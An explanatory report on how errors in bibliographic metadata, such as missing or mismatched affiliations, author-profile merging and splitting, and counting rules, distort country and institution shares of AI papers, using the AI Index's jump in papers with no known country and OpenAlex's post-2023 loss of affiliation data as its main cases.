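# How bibliographic metadata errors distort measurements of AI research capacity by country and institution

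## From the author line of a paper to a country's share

Measurements of AI research capacity by country and institution rely largely on bibliographic metadata, the structured record of a paper's title, authors, affiliations, date, venue and references. To measure how much AI research comes from Canada, an analyst searches a database for AI papers with a Canadian affiliation and counts the records. Counts of researchers work in much the same way, but use author names instead of affiliations. Both counts depend on software that links each record to organisations and people, and that software makes mistakes.

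Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest edition of a yearly report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, probably has the best-known count of AI papers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes another through its AI Policy Observatory. The US government's *Science and Engineering Indicators* counts papers in all of science by country, using data from the Scopus database. Governments want such figures because they are an easy way to compare national strength. Papers are public and dated, so counting them gives a long and consistent series, although the AI Index acknowledges that volume does not measure quality. Forecasters of AI progress use counts of researchers to measure the human effort going into the field. Funders and universities use the same author affiliations to check whether an applicant has ties to organisations on government watch lists.

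Four databases supply most of the numbers. PubMed is the US National Library of Medicine's free index of biomedical literature. Web of Science, a subscription product, grew out of the Science Citation Index that Eugene Garfield created in 1963. The publisher Elsevier launched a competitor, Scopus, in 2004, with more journals in the social sciences and in languages other than English. OpenAlex is a free database that a nonprofit opened in 2022 to replace the discontinued Microsoft Academic Graph. In November 2025 it held 271 million works, plus another 192 million with poorer metadata, according to Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*.

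### One paper, step by step

"Pruning vision models for underwater cameras", an invented paper, has three authors. Wei Zhang works at Nanjing University in China. Claire Martin works at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver, Canada. Daniel Roy works at both UBC and Harbour Vision, a small Vancouver company. A perfect record would hold four links between an author and an employer, covering three organisations and two countries.

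The authors begin by typing their details into a journal's submission system. Publishers have traditionally stored each affiliation as a single piece of free text, with department, city and country all in one field. In *Announcing a new affiliation matching strategy* (2025), the Research Organization Registry (ROR), which keeps an open list of research organisations with permanent identifiers, gives this as the reason papers are hard to connect to organisations. Authors also leave things out. Roy, say, gives his second employer as "Harbour Vision Inc." and omits the city and country. Real authors often do this. In *Red alert*, Liu and Wang (2025) looked at 6,964 Scopus records from the French research organisation CNRS that had no country, and found that 45.9% lacked the word "France" in the affiliation.

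Next the publisher registers the paper with Crossref, which issues its DOI (a permanent identifier) and stores the metadata the publisher deposits. Crossref does not clean these deposits, and much of the content is voluntary. Leiden Madtrics' *Crossref as a source of open bibliographic metadata for preprints* explains that only the title and date are mandatory for a preprint, so the preprint server may leave out the affiliations and even the authors. Among the large journal publishers, Wiley shares affiliations through Crossref, but Elsevier and Springer Nature do not, according to *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, 2025). Johnson (2026) reports that of the 20 largest publishers, only the American Physical Society earned an A for its recent deposits from a tool that scores their completeness.

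Policy doesn't explain all of these gaps. De Jonge and Kramer (2026), in *Manuscript submission systems and metadata completeness in Crossref*, point to production systems, since a publisher can deposit only what it captured at submission and kept until publication. In a support-forum post titled *OJS 3.4.0-5*, a user of the journal software OJS describes an export to Crossref that dropped every affiliation without an error message.

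The database then collects the record. Where Crossref and PubMed have no affiliations, OpenAlex tries to read them from the publisher's web page, which can work for some of a paper's authors and fail for others. It might find the text for Martin and Roy, for example, but not for Zhang. Lovakov and Sterligov's *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) examined 4,645 cases in which Scopus credited a paper to a German institution and OpenAlex did not, all from journals where the two databases disagreed badly. In 599 of these cases, OpenAlex had no affiliation text for the relevant author although it had some for the co-authors.

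The next step, affiliation matching, links each affiliation string to an identified organisation. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* reports that publications refer to UBC by almost 200,000 distinct strings, counting departments, translations and typing errors. The current matcher, in use since 28 September 2026, picks about 18 candidate institutions for a string, scores each one, and selects none, one or several. According to OpenAlex's *Raw affiliation strings*, it names exactly the right institutions for 89% of a random sample of strings.

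The matcher can only choose from organisations that have a ROR record, and small companies often have none. Harbour Vision has none, but suppose that a Californian firm called Harbor Vision does, and the matcher links Roy to California. OpenAlex made a similar false match when it linked papers from the University of Arizona's Optical Sciences Center, which has no record of its own, to an unrelated company named Optical Sciences. The matcher can also miss links. If an institution's papers print a form of its name that is not among the aliases in its ROR record, matching will keep failing on new strings, as OpenAlex's *AI curation guide* warns, and the institution can lose papers year after year.

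The country usually comes from the ROR record of the matched organisation. If nothing matches but the address names a country, OpenAlex takes the country from the text, so an affiliation can have a country but no institution. If Roy had written "Vancouver, Canada" after the company's name, the paper might have avoided the error. Other databases make different errors at this step. Liu and Wang found about 301,000 Scopus records that had no country even though their affiliations contained "USA", apparently because Scopus expected "United States". Around 6,400 more were misfiled under the misspelling "United Kingdon".

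The invented paper now has three links in the database: Martin to UBC, Roy to UBC, and Roy to a company in California. Two of the three are correct, so precision (the share of the database's links that are correct) is 2/3. The database has two of the four true links, so recall is 1/2. The two measures can differ widely. In one check that Borrego and Urbano describe, OpenAlex found 93% of the papers of École des Ponts, a French engineering school, but 24% of the papers it listed for the school belonged to other institutions.

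In the country count, China has lost the paper and the United States has gained it. Because the paper has two known countries, it will not be counted among those with none. A table that reports how many papers lack a country therefore misses some of these errors.

Counting researchers takes one more step, author name disambiguation, which means deciding which papers the same person wrote. OpenAlex compares details such as names, co-authors, employers, topics and citations, then assigns each paper to one of over 120 million author profiles, each meant to hold one person's papers. OpenAlex's *Disambiguation* calls the two possible errors merging and splitting. If another Wei Zhang studies battery chemistry and the database puts both people's papers in one profile, it has merged them, and China's count is one researcher too low. If Claire Martin published her early work as C. Dubois and now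 has two profiles, the database has split her work, and Canada's count is one too high.

Precision and recall also apply to author profiles. A merged profile with ten papers by each Wei Zhang has 100% recall for the first man, because it contains all his work, but only 50% precision, because half the papers aren't his. When Martin's work is split between two profiles, each has 100% precision because every paper in it is hers, but its recall is below 100% because some of her papers are in the other profile.

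Both errors occur even in well-maintained parts of the database. Borrego and Urbano found the papers of the economist Claudia Goldin, a Nobel laureate whom OpenAlex's home page offered as a sample search, split across three profiles. Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*, reported a profile that seemed to combine one paper's author with a biomedical researcher. An ORCID iD, a number that researchers register for themselves and attach to their papers, would settle many such cases. But only about one authorship in six has one, according to figures in OpenAlex's *ORCID*, and publishers sometimes attach it to the wrong co-author. Errors in one step can also cause errors in another. Disambiguation relies partly on employers, so Roy's false link to California makes it a little more likely that his next paper ends up in a new profile.

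### Dividing the credit

Even when a paper's record is perfect, someone has to decide how much of the paper each country gets. Whole counting, which the AI Index uses, gives every country or institution on the paper one full credit. Fractional counting divides a single credit. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) compares division by author, address, organisation and country. The choice matters most for someone like Roy, who has two employers. For the invented paper, with all four links correct, the credits are as follows.

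| Rule | China | Canada | UBC | Harbour Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional, by country | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | – |
| Fractional, by organisation | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fractional, by author | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

None of these is an error. *A discussion of measuring the top-1 percent most-highly cited publications* (2022) treats whole counts as a measure of participation, and recommends fractional counts for evaluation because they add up to 100%. Whole counts add up to more, because the example paper adds two to the countries' combined total. The choice of rule can change a ranking. In *India's rank and global share in scientific research* (2020), whole counting puts the United Kingdom third in the world with 161,910 papers and India fifth with 150,013. Fractional counting lowers the United Kingdom's position relative to India's, because British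 authors write a larger share of their papers with foreign coauthors. Two reports that use different rules can therefore disagree even if every record in both is correct.

### Equal and unequal errors

The counts still have value because many errors cancel out when the result is a share. Suppose that a database loses the country data for half of all papers, regardless of where they come from. A country that wrote 30% of all papers will still have about 30% of the papers that still have country data. With 100,000 papers worldwide, chance would typically move its share by only 0.15 of a percentage point. Its absolute count would halve, however, and chance affects small units more. A university with 40 papers should expect to keep 20, but could easily end up with 16 or 24.

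The trouble starts when the losses are unequal. Let p be a country's true share of papers, r1 the chance that a paper from that country has its country recorded, and r2 the same chance for a paper from elsewhere. Of all papers, a fraction p·r1 correctly carries the country's name and (1−p)·r2 carries some other country's. Analysts often drop the papers with no known country and compute the share among the rest, the known-only share:

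known-only share = p·r1 / (p·r1 + (1−p)·r2)

With p = 0.30, r1 = 0.50 and r2 = 0.67, the numerator is 0.15 and the denominator is 0.15 + 0.469 = 0.619, which gives about 0.24. A country that wrote 30% of the papers therefore appears to have written about 24%, or 15% if the analyst keeps the unknown papers in the total.

The unknown share in this example, the part of the total with no country, is 38%, close to the 39.3% that the AI Index reports for AI papers from 2024. But the size of the bias can't be inferred from the unknown share. If every paper had a 62% chance of having its country recorded, the unknown share would also be 38%, but the known-only share would be the correct 30%. The bias depends on the ratio of r1 to r2. Rates of 0.75 and 1.00 produce nearly the same error as 0.50 and 0.67, but with an unknown share of just 7.5%, because all the missing papers come from the one country.

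The formula applies only if each paper belongs to a single country and any country recorded is correct. False matches need a separate calculation. If the database assigns a fraction e of all papers to a wrong organisation, and a fraction q of those misassigned papers goes to the country of interest, that country's share changes from p to p + e·(q − p). The error is zero only if q equals p, and q could well be higher for a country with an unusually large number of registered organisations. At an error rate of 2%, however, a country with a true share of 30% would gain less than half a percentage point even if it received half of the misassigned papers, so missing data seem to be the larger problem for countries. For a small company, a handful of misassigned papers could exceed its real output.

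Good evidence shows that recording rates differ, sometimes enormously. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026) reports that more than 60% of all works in OpenAlex had no country recorded in every year from 2000 to 2005. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists* (2025) examined two million recent papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and found that OpenAlex lacked an institution for only 2.8% of first authors. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) checked 30 African publications that OpenAlex held and its commercial rivals did not: 17 had no affiliation text and 23 had no institution. That sample is tiny, but a lower recording rate for African publications is plausible. A country's rate depends on where its researchers publish, and those who use journals that deposit poor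 metadata will lose more papers.

### Papers that are absent, and papers that are not called AI

Two reports can also disagree for reasons unrelated to affiliations. One is coverage, meaning which papers a database contains. For 2020–2025, Lovakov and Sterligov found 48,362 records for the journal *Cancer Research* in OpenAlex and 2,562 in Scopus. For some journals, OpenAlex indexes conference abstracts and other short items that Scopus leaves out, and the largest gaps are in medicine. Scopus had more records for the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, a venue that matters for AI, with 2,022 compared with 91 in OpenAlex. Coverage can also favour particular countries. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond openness*, found only 37% of China's core Chinese-language journals in OpenAlex. The unknown share does not include papers missing from the database, so the formula above does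 not account for them.

To isolate affiliation errors, Lovakov and Sterligov kept only the 639 of 2,032 journals for which OpenAlex and Scopus held nearly the same number of papers, within about 5%. If an institution's counts still differed in those journals, coverage was an unlikely explanation. This method doesn't separate the two causes perfectly, because a metadata error can look like a gap in coverage. Zhang and colleagues searched OpenAlex by DOI and found 192,108 articles that a search by journal had missed, mostly because the record lacked the journal's identifying number.

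Subject classification, the decision about which papers are AI, is the other source of disagreement. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) describes the OECD's rule, which counts a paper if OpenAlex has tagged it as artificial intelligence or machine learning. A computer vision paper counts only if it also has one of those tags. The AI Index runs its own classifier over titles and abstracts and includes computer vision among its AI topics. The paper on underwater cameras could therefore add to China's and Canada's totals in one report but not the other, even if both record every affiliation correctly. Missing metadata can also affect classification. In November 2025, 40% of OpenAlex records had no abstract, which leaves a classifier that reads titles and abstracts with little more than the title for those records.

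## The AI Index and papers with no known country

According to the AI Index, China's share of the world's AI papers fell from 23.20% in 2023 to 17.76% in 2024, and the United States' share fell from 9.20% to 7.29%. The shares of Europe, India and the rest of the world fell too. Only the share of papers with no known country grew, from 20.65% to 39.25%.

Stanford HAI has counted papers with OpenAlex since its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. Earlier editions used other data providers and other ways of identifying AI papers, so their figures are not strictly comparable. The Index selects AI papers from the English-language papers that OpenAlex labels as computer science, which gave about 242,700 papers for 2023 and 257,900 for 2024. It takes each author's countries from OpenAlex, which usually gets them from the affiliations on the paper but may also infer them from the author's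 most recent publications. The Index uses whole counting and puts papers with missing affiliations in an "unknown" category, which is included in the total.

The printed shares add up to exactly 100%. Whole counts divided by the number of papers would add up to more, so the Index apparently divides by the total number of credits and gives each unknown paper one credit. If so, the unknown category for 2024 holds at least 101,000 papers and more than 39.25% of all papers. If papers with a known country earned 1.2 credits on average, for example, the category would hold about 44% of all papers. The appendix doesn't specify whether a paper with one known and one missing affiliation also earns an "unknown" credit. If it does, fewer papers have no known country at all than the category's total.

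### The two editions side by side

A country's known-only share is its share divided by the total for all known countries, which was 79.35% for 2023 and 60.75% for 2024. China's known-only share was 29.2% in both years (23.20/79.35 and 17.76/60.75).

| | 2023, as printed | 2024, as printed | 2023, known-only | 2024, known-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.20% | 17.76% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Europe | 15.22% | 11.05% | 19.2% | 18.2% |
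| India | 9.22% | 7.55% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| United States | 9.20% | 7.29% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Rest of the world | 22.51% | 17.10% | 28.4% | 28.1% |
| Unknown | 20.65% | 39.25% | – | – |

China's share did not change, and the American share rose slightly. The apparent falls come from the larger unknown share, except perhaps in Europe, whose known-only share fell by one percentage point. The Index's separate figures for seven world regions show the same pattern. North America's known-only share went from 12.8% to 13.1%, and East Asia and the Pacific's from 42.7% to 42.2%.

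The printed shares can't be taken at face value. Converted into rough numbers of papers, they imply that China's output fell from about 56,000 to 46,000, a drop of almost a fifth, and that every other row except "unknown" fell too, in a year when the world total grew by 6%. Output can't fall everywhere while the total rises, so the missing papers must belong to some of these countries. Stanford HAI describes the jump in the unknown share as "a spike that likely reflects changes in metadata coverage", which fits the loss of affiliation data that Jahn found in OpenAlex.

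The Index includes unknown papers in its total for countries but leaves them out of its chart of universities, companies and other sectors. Other analysts leave them out of country totals too. Poleg, in *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, counts only AI articles with at least one known country, and finds that China appears on roughly twice as many of them as the United States in 2025. The ratio between two countries is a convenient check because it is the same with or without the unknown papers. In the Index, China's share was 2.5 times the American share in 2023 and 2.4 times in 2024.

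### A reported American decline of 3 points

The 2026 edition nevertheless reports that the United States "saw a decline of 3 percentage points in publication share". A fall from 9.20% to 7.29% is a decline of 1.9 points. For a 3-point decline, the 2023 share would have to be about 10.3%.

OpenAlex revises old records, so Stanford HAI may have recalculated 2023 from newer data. The 2026 edition gives no revised country shares for that year, but two of its other figures suggest that little changed. It reports 6.3% growth in AI papers, which implies about 242,600 papers in 2023, almost exactly the number in the 2025 edition. The sentence that reports the decline also gives the American share of citations in 2023 as 13.03%, the same as in the 2025 edition.

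Another possibility is a mix-up between the United States and North America, though this is only a guess from the arithmetic. North America's share for 2023 was 10.31% in the 2025 edition, 3.02 points above the American share for 2024. Stanford corrected other numbers on these pages but left the sentence about the American decline unchanged. The full text of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), for example, gives the share of AI papers in journals as 47%, where the separately published chapter has 62.8%.

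Revised data could show that some of the decline was real. If the 2023 share was 10.3% and the unknown share stayed at 20.65%, the American share of papers with a known country would have fallen from 13.0% to 12.0%. Growth in the unknown category would still account for about 2.4 points of the 3-point decline.

### Who wrote the missing papers?

A known-only share is accurate only if the missing papers come from the same mix of countries as the known ones. The shares stayed stable while the unknown category nearly doubled, which is some evidence that the mix is the same. If the newly missing papers had been disproportionately Chinese, China's known-only share should have dropped.

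But a real increase in China's output could have hidden such a drop. According to the 2025 edition, China's share has risen steadily since 2016, so a flat year might be a sign that Chinese papers lost their affiliations more often than others. The comparison also shows only what happened when more papers lost their country, so it can't test the papers that already had no known country in 2023.

The most cautious approach is to calculate the extremes without assuming anything about the papers with no known country. If none of these papers for 2024 were Chinese, China's share would be 17.8%, and if all of them were, it would be 57.0%. The same calculation gives the United States a share between 7.3% and 46.5%. These bounds are approximate because they assign each unknown paper to one country, whereas a paper with both Chinese and American authors would count once for each country and enlarge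 the total.

The two ranges overlap, so the known papers alone do not prove that China is ahead, but China is still more likely to be ahead. The two countries can't both be at the top of their ranges, and the United States reaches its maximum only if every unknown paper is American. To equal China's total, the United States would need a share of the unknown papers 27 percentage points larger than China's, but among the known papers China's share is 17 points larger than the American one.

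China and the United States could have produced equal numbers of papers only if OpenAlex recorded the country of Chinese papers 2.4 times as often as that of American papers. This would be the case, for example, if it recorded the country for 90% of Chinese papers and 37% of American papers.

Other places in the ranking are less secure. Europe would catch China if its share of the unknown papers was 17 percentage points larger than China's, which is still a big gap. India's lead over the United States for third place means little, because it was only 0.02 of a percentage point in 2023 and would reverse if the US share of the unknown papers was 0.7 of a point larger than India's.

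### Evidence on the direction of the bias

*Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (Zheng, Miao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available evidence on Chinese papers. It compares China's output across all subjects in a June 2024 copy of OpenAlex with its output in Web of Science and Scopus. The English-language totals were almost identical from 2016 onwards. This is mildly reassuring about the 2023 shares, but OpenAlex covers more publications than the other two, so its extra Chinese papers could be offsetting some that were recorded without a country. The comparison can't settle the question for 2024, because the copy predates half of that year's papers.

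Zheng and colleagues also cite earlier work on an October 2022 copy of OpenAlex, which found that over 60% of articles lacked institutional data and that this left Chinese institutions notably under-represented. If that pattern holds for AI, the known-only share understates China's output. Suppose OpenAlex recorded the country for only half of China's AI papers in 2024. China's true share would then be 17.76/0.5, or 35.5%, and OpenAlex would have recorded the country for about 67% of all other AI papers. The known-only share of 29.2% would be more than 6 percentage points too low.

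Zheng and colleagues' main finding concerns the years before 2016, for which OpenAlex took in large numbers of papers from CNKI, China's biggest bibliographic database. These made up 60–70% of China's papers from 2003 to 2011, 34.7% in 2014 and almost none by 2016. OpenAlex labelled many of them as English, but when Zheng and colleagues read a sample, 99% were in Chinese. The Index's series starts in 2013 and is meant to cover only English-language papers. Its first few years may therefore include Chinese-language papers that later years do not, which would make 2016 an artificially low starting point for China's rise. It is unclear how many of the CNKI papers were about AI.

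The bias could also run against the United States. About 62,500 of the AI papers that the Index counted for 2024 were in repositories such as arXiv, where researchers post papers before or instead of publishing them formally. Preprint servers can register papers without affiliations, so a country whose researchers rely heavily on preprints, as American AI researchers may well do, could lose more of its papers. Differences between publishers matter too. Lovakov and Sterligov found that for some publishers OpenAlex had fewer papers than Scopus for almost every German institution, so reweighting the papers with known countries by publisher could remove some of the bias.

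The Index lists an author's "limited publication record" as one reason a paper's country may be unknown. OpenAlex can sometimes fill a gap from an author's other papers, but a student with only one paper has no others. Countries with many newcomers to AI research could lose more papers for this reason, though nobody seems to have measured the effect.

China's lead over the United States looks reliable, but the 29.2% figure is much less certain and could plausibly be off by several points in either direction.

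### Citations have fewer gaps

The Index also divides up citations, and the unknown share of these is much smaller. In the 2025 edition's figures for 2023, China received 22.60% of citations to AI papers, Europe 20.90%, the United States 13.03% and India 6.10%. Papers with no known country received 7.54%.

Papers with no known country had 20.65% of the credits for publications but 7.54% of those for citations, so on average they drew roughly a third as many citations as papers with a known country. There are several plausible explanations. Widely cited papers often appear with publishers that supply fuller metadata, and more people are likely to notice and correct mistakes in their records. Conference abstracts and other short items often have poor records and rarely attract citations. A poor record can also lower a paper's citation count directly, because software may fail to match other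 papers' references to it.

*Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) found a similar pattern when it traced chains of citations from research funded by the US National Science Foundation to later patents. OpenAlex had a country for 70.4% of the 45.9 million papers that could be linked to a patent, and for 95.2% of the 683,222 papers on the shortest chains. This is only suggestive evidence that papers on which others build have better records, because the papers on the shortest chains are close to American-funded research and may differ from the rest in field and age.

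With so few citations unassigned, the worst-case bounds become useful. China's share of citations for 2023 lies between 22.6% and 30.1%, and the American share between 13.0% and 20.6%. These ranges don't overlap, so on this measure China was ahead of the United States wherever the unknown papers came from, provided the recorded countries are right. Europe's range, 20.9% to 28.4%, overlaps China's, so either could have been ahead of the other.

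The calculation can't be repeated for 2024 because the 2026 edition doesn't give the unknown share of citations. It gives China 20.6%, Europe 19.5% and the United States 12.6%, but the chart it cites for these figures shows publications by region instead. All three shares are a little lower than in 2023, which could mean that the unknown share of citations also grew.

### The Index's caveats and the headlines

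Stanford HAI acknowledges many of these limits. It warns that some research never appears in the databases, and adds in the 2025 edition that counting only computer science papers probably misses AI work in other fields. Metadata for a given year may not arrive until the middle of the next year, so the data in each edition ends well before its publication date. The notes list reasons why a paper's country may be missing, including omitted institution names, attribution to a group, and inconsistent document types. The Index describes checking affiliations only for its list of the 100 most-cited papers.

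Other databases have the same problem, according to the notes, and Liu and Wang provide evidence from Scopus. Nearly 1.9 million Scopus records list an affiliation but no country, and these are only 12.4% of all its records without a country. Scopus has sudden jumps too. About 4% of its records had an affiliation but no country in a typical year between 1900 and 1982, but 16.7% did in 1985.

The 2026 edition mentions the American decline and then the spike in the share of papers with no known country, but doesn't connect the two. That connection is the most important caveat for readers who compare years. Without it, they could easily conclude that American researchers are producing a smaller part of the world's AI papers, although the figures for papers with a known country show no such decline.

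Much of the publicity avoided this problem by reporting only the ranking, without percentages. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), Stanford's own summary, says that China leads in publication volume, as does the headline of the Chinese state news agency's *China leads in AI publications, patents* (Xinhua, 2026). That claim is probably correct.

Percentages caused more trouble. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* opens with a summary that gives China "17.8% of AI publications". Nearly half of the remaining 82.2% has no known country, but most readers would assume that other countries wrote all of it. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) attributes a Chinese share of 23.2% to the new report, but that is the previous edition's figure for 2023. The article sets it beside the new citation share of 20.6%. The outdated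 figure happens to be closer than the current one to China's share of papers with a known country. Someone who read both articles without knowing about the papers with no known country might think China had lost almost a quarter of its share in a single year.

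## The loss of affiliation data in OpenAlex after 2023

OpenAlex lists an institution for a much smaller share of recent papers than of older ones. In a copy of the database from September 2025, 95% of the 2023 articles in a large group of journals had at least one institution, but only 61% of the 2025 articles did. After a new version of OpenAlex came out that November, the figures fell to 84% and 54%. Jahn found that the decline began with articles from 2024, the year the AI Index's unknown share nearly doubled. Publishers caused some of the losses by withholding affiliations, and faults in OpenAlex's software seem to have caused the rest. Repairs in 2026 recovered many of the missing affiliations, so the size of the gap depends on when an analyst downloaded the data.

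### How an affiliation reaches OpenAlex

OpenAlex's *Institutions and Raw Affiliation String Parsing* lists Crossref, PubMed, ROR, Microsoft Academic Graph and publishers' websites as OpenAlex's sources of institution data. ROR identifies organisations but doesn't link them to papers, and the discontinued Microsoft Academic Graph doesn't cover new papers. OpenAlex's *How it's built* also lists repositories, more than 50 million open-access PDFs, and direct feeds from some publishers.

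Crossref would be the simplest source, but only about one in three journal articles from 2023 and 2024 has affiliations there. Nees Jan van Eck of Leiden University presented this figure at a roundtable that Crossref co-organised in November 2025. According to the participants, some publishers deliberately keep affiliations back because they have invested in cleaning them and see them as added value. Some submission systems ask for an affiliation only from the corresponding author, the one who deals with the journal. Crossref recommends affiliations but doesn't require them, as its staff told a user in *Can Publishers Help Fix CrossRef Affiliations Metadata Issues?*

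Other publishers lose the data by accident. In *Fixing the Leaky Metadata Pipeline*, Johnson (2026) interviewed the creator of the tool that scores publishers' deposits, who said that most gaps arise this way. When a publisher switches on a field, coverage typically improves across all its journals, whatever their subject. Missing affiliations therefore tend to cluster by publisher.

Suppose that neither Crossref nor PubMed has affiliations for the invented paper on underwater cameras, and that the publisher's website blocks crawlers. If no repository or open PDF provides the affiliations either, the record has three authors but no affiliation strings. The matcher then can't assign the paper an institution or a country, and an analyst counts it as unknown.

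### Older gaps

Missing institutions were common long before 2024. The earlier work that Zheng and colleagues cite classified about 122 million journal articles by whether their institutional information was full, partially missing or completely missing, and found gaps in over 60% of them. About 47% of the 367 million author entries on those articles had no institution, and 53% of first authors had none. Analysts can use OpenAlex's own list of institutions to complete a partial entry, but not to fill in a record with no institutional information.

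The gaps were worst for early years and for the social sciences and humanities. Jahn's 95% for 2023 covers recent articles from large publishers, so a high rate of gaps across the whole database doesn't contradict it.

A different problem affects Chinese journals, whose affiliation text OpenAlex often fails to link to an institution. Zhang and colleagues found affiliation text for 68% of the Chinese journal articles in OpenAlex but a linked institution for only 44%, so about a third of the articles with affiliation text had no linked institution. China's DOI agencies offer no standardised open service comparable to Crossref's, which probably contributes to the poor metadata. These gaps matter little for the AI Index, which is meant to count only papers in English, but they would lower China's share in a count that included every language.

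### The same articles in two snapshots

Jahn, who works at the Göttingen State and University Library, compared the September 2025 snapshot with one made after the November release of Walden, the rewritten version of OpenAlex. The comparison covered 13,462,902 articles published between 2018 and 2025 in journals that 25 publishers had included in open-access agreements with Bibsam, a Swedish library consortium. Jahn removed front matter and other items that weren't research, and matched the same articles in both snapshots by DOI, so new or deleted papers can't explain a difference between the two.

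| Articles with an institution | September 2025 snapshot | Walden snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| All publishers, 2023 | 95% | 84% |
| All publishers, 2025 | 61% | 54% |
| Elsevier, 2025 | about a third | 6.3% |

Over all eight years, the Walden snapshot listed an institution for 1,276,633 fewer articles, or 9.5% of the sample. Coverage of author names did not decline similarly. The true loss of affiliations is probably larger, because Jahn counted an article as covered if at least one author had an institution. An article that lost the affiliations of four of its five authors would still count as covered.

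Elsevier, the largest publisher in the sample, contributed most to the decline. In the September snapshot, OpenAlex had an institution for 96% of Elsevier's 2020 articles and 94% of its 2023 articles. On 15 December, Jahn looked up 500 of the Elsevier articles from 2025 that had no affiliations in the Walden snapshot, and found that about a quarter had since gained them. If the same share of all such articles had gained affiliations, Elsevier's coverage for 2025 had risen from 6.3% to about 30%, close to its level in the September snapshot.

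Losses this concentrated can distort country shares. Suppose that OpenAlex records the country for 6.3% of Elsevier's articles and 80% of everyone else's. If a country publishes 40% of its papers with Elsevier, OpenAlex would record the country for about 51% of them. For the rest of the world, publishing 25% with Elsevier, the figure would be about 62%. If that country produced 30% of all papers, its share of the papers with a known country would be 26%, solely because it publishes more with Elsevier.

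Jahn had found OpenAlex's affiliation data comparable with that in Scopus and Web of Science for tracking open access in subscription journals. After the new results, Jahn warned users of a dashboard built on OpenAlex not to rely on its data from 2024 onwards. Analysts who chose OpenAlex because of tests on older papers should be equally careful with recent ones.

### Publishers or software?

Jahn attributes the loss to some publishers not giving Crossref their affiliations, and to technical problems at OpenAlex. The number of articles with an institution stayed stable across the two snapshots for Wiley, which deposits affiliations, while Elsevier, which doesn't, lost coverage in every year.

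But missing deposits alone can't explain the timing. If Elsevier was already withholding affiliations in 2023, OpenAlex must have found them elsewhere for 94% of that year's articles. Elsevier's policy made OpenAlex dependent on other sources, and the losses came when those sources failed. Springer Nature doesn't deposit affiliations either, yet coverage of its 2025 articles rose after the move to Walden, so OpenAlex can sometimes do without a publisher's deposits, though not reliably.

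OpenAlex most likely loses the affiliations when it reads publishers' web pages. Simon Porter, in *No shortcuts to research information citizenship* (February 2026), says that the defences publishers set up against AI companies' crawlers also blocked OpenAlex. He attributes the sharp drop at the end of 2025 to this blocking and to problems in the new code, but gives no figures for how much each contributed. His employer, Digital Science, sells the rival database Dimensions. If the blocking began only at the end of 2025, it also cannot explain the gaps in the September snapshot.

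The two snapshots show roughly when the losses occurred, but not what caused them. In September, coverage of 2025 articles was already 34 percentage points lower than coverage of 2023 articles. Walden then reduced coverage of 2025 articles by another 7 points and coverage of 2023 articles by 11 points. OpenAlex already had the lost 2023 affiliations in September, so its own software is the most likely cause of that loss, although blocking could have contributed if Walden had to collect the web pages again.

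Users noticed the change at once. Sterligov (2025) reported in *changing counts of papers linked to institutions?* that a script for counting institutions' papers often gave different results for the same queries after the release.

Searches by institution could also miss papers whose records were complete. Fattori (2026), in *Affiliation loss in 100+ authors works*, found that these searches ignored every author after the hundredth. A physics paper with 337 authors, one of them at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, was missing from that university's results. Where a large collaboration lists its authors alphabetically, an institution could lose papers because its researchers' surnames came late in the alphabet. OpenAlex has since fixed this, as Lovakov and Sterligov confirm.

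### Computer science and medicine

If OpenAlex can't read the publisher's page for an Elsevier article about cancer, it can usually get the affiliations from PubMed, which supplies them for the biomedical articles it covers. An Elsevier article about robotics usually has no such backup, so it is more likely to end up without a country. Computer science should therefore have lost more affiliation data than medicine.

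Porter provides some support for this. Outside PubMed, about 40% of OpenAlex's journal articles from 2025 depend on affiliations read from publishers' web pages. But that group includes everything from physics to history, and the figure measures how many articles were at risk of losing their data rather than how many lost it. By contrast, OpenAlex lacked an institution for just 2.8% of first authors in the PubMed Central sample in *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists*. Those papers date from 2021 to 2024, and the OpenAlex snapshot is from March 2026, after some of the repairs, so timing could explain part of the difference.

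A fair test would compare medical and computer science journals from the same publisher in the same snapshot, but nobody seems to have published one. Computer science probably lost more affiliation data than medicine, though the size of the difference is unknown.

Conferences add to the uncertainty, because much of computer science appears in their proceedings and Jahn studied only journals. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared the September snapshot with one from February 2026. Among records for papers from 2018 to 2024, the number with a conference as their source had fallen by 42%, from 1.33 million to 769,000. Many of these papers may still be in the database but no longer labelled as conference papers, since the number of records with no source type rose by 4.7 million. An analyst who selects conference papers by source type would still miss them.

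### Guessing an employer from other papers

When a paper's record lacks an affiliation, a database can copy one from the author's other papers. The AI Index lists this as one way OpenAlex may assign a country. It works well for people who stay in one job. But if a researcher moved from Vancouver to Paris and the record of her first paper there lacked an affiliation, the software would assign the paper to Canada.

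Errors in author profiles make guesses about missing affiliations less accurate. Suppose the database has merged two researchers named Wei Zhang, a battery chemist in Singapore and someone in another country who wrote a paper on underwater cameras. It could then assign the camera paper to Singapore. The share of papers with unknown affiliations would fall and the data would look more complete, but Singapore would have gained a paper it had nothing to do with.

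In *bad data quality for affiliations*, McCurley (2025) reports being listed by OpenAlex at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, a country McCurley had never visited. McCurley suspected that OpenAlex fills in missing information, but almost all of McCurley's papers carried a normal affiliation, so a matching or reading error is at least as plausible.

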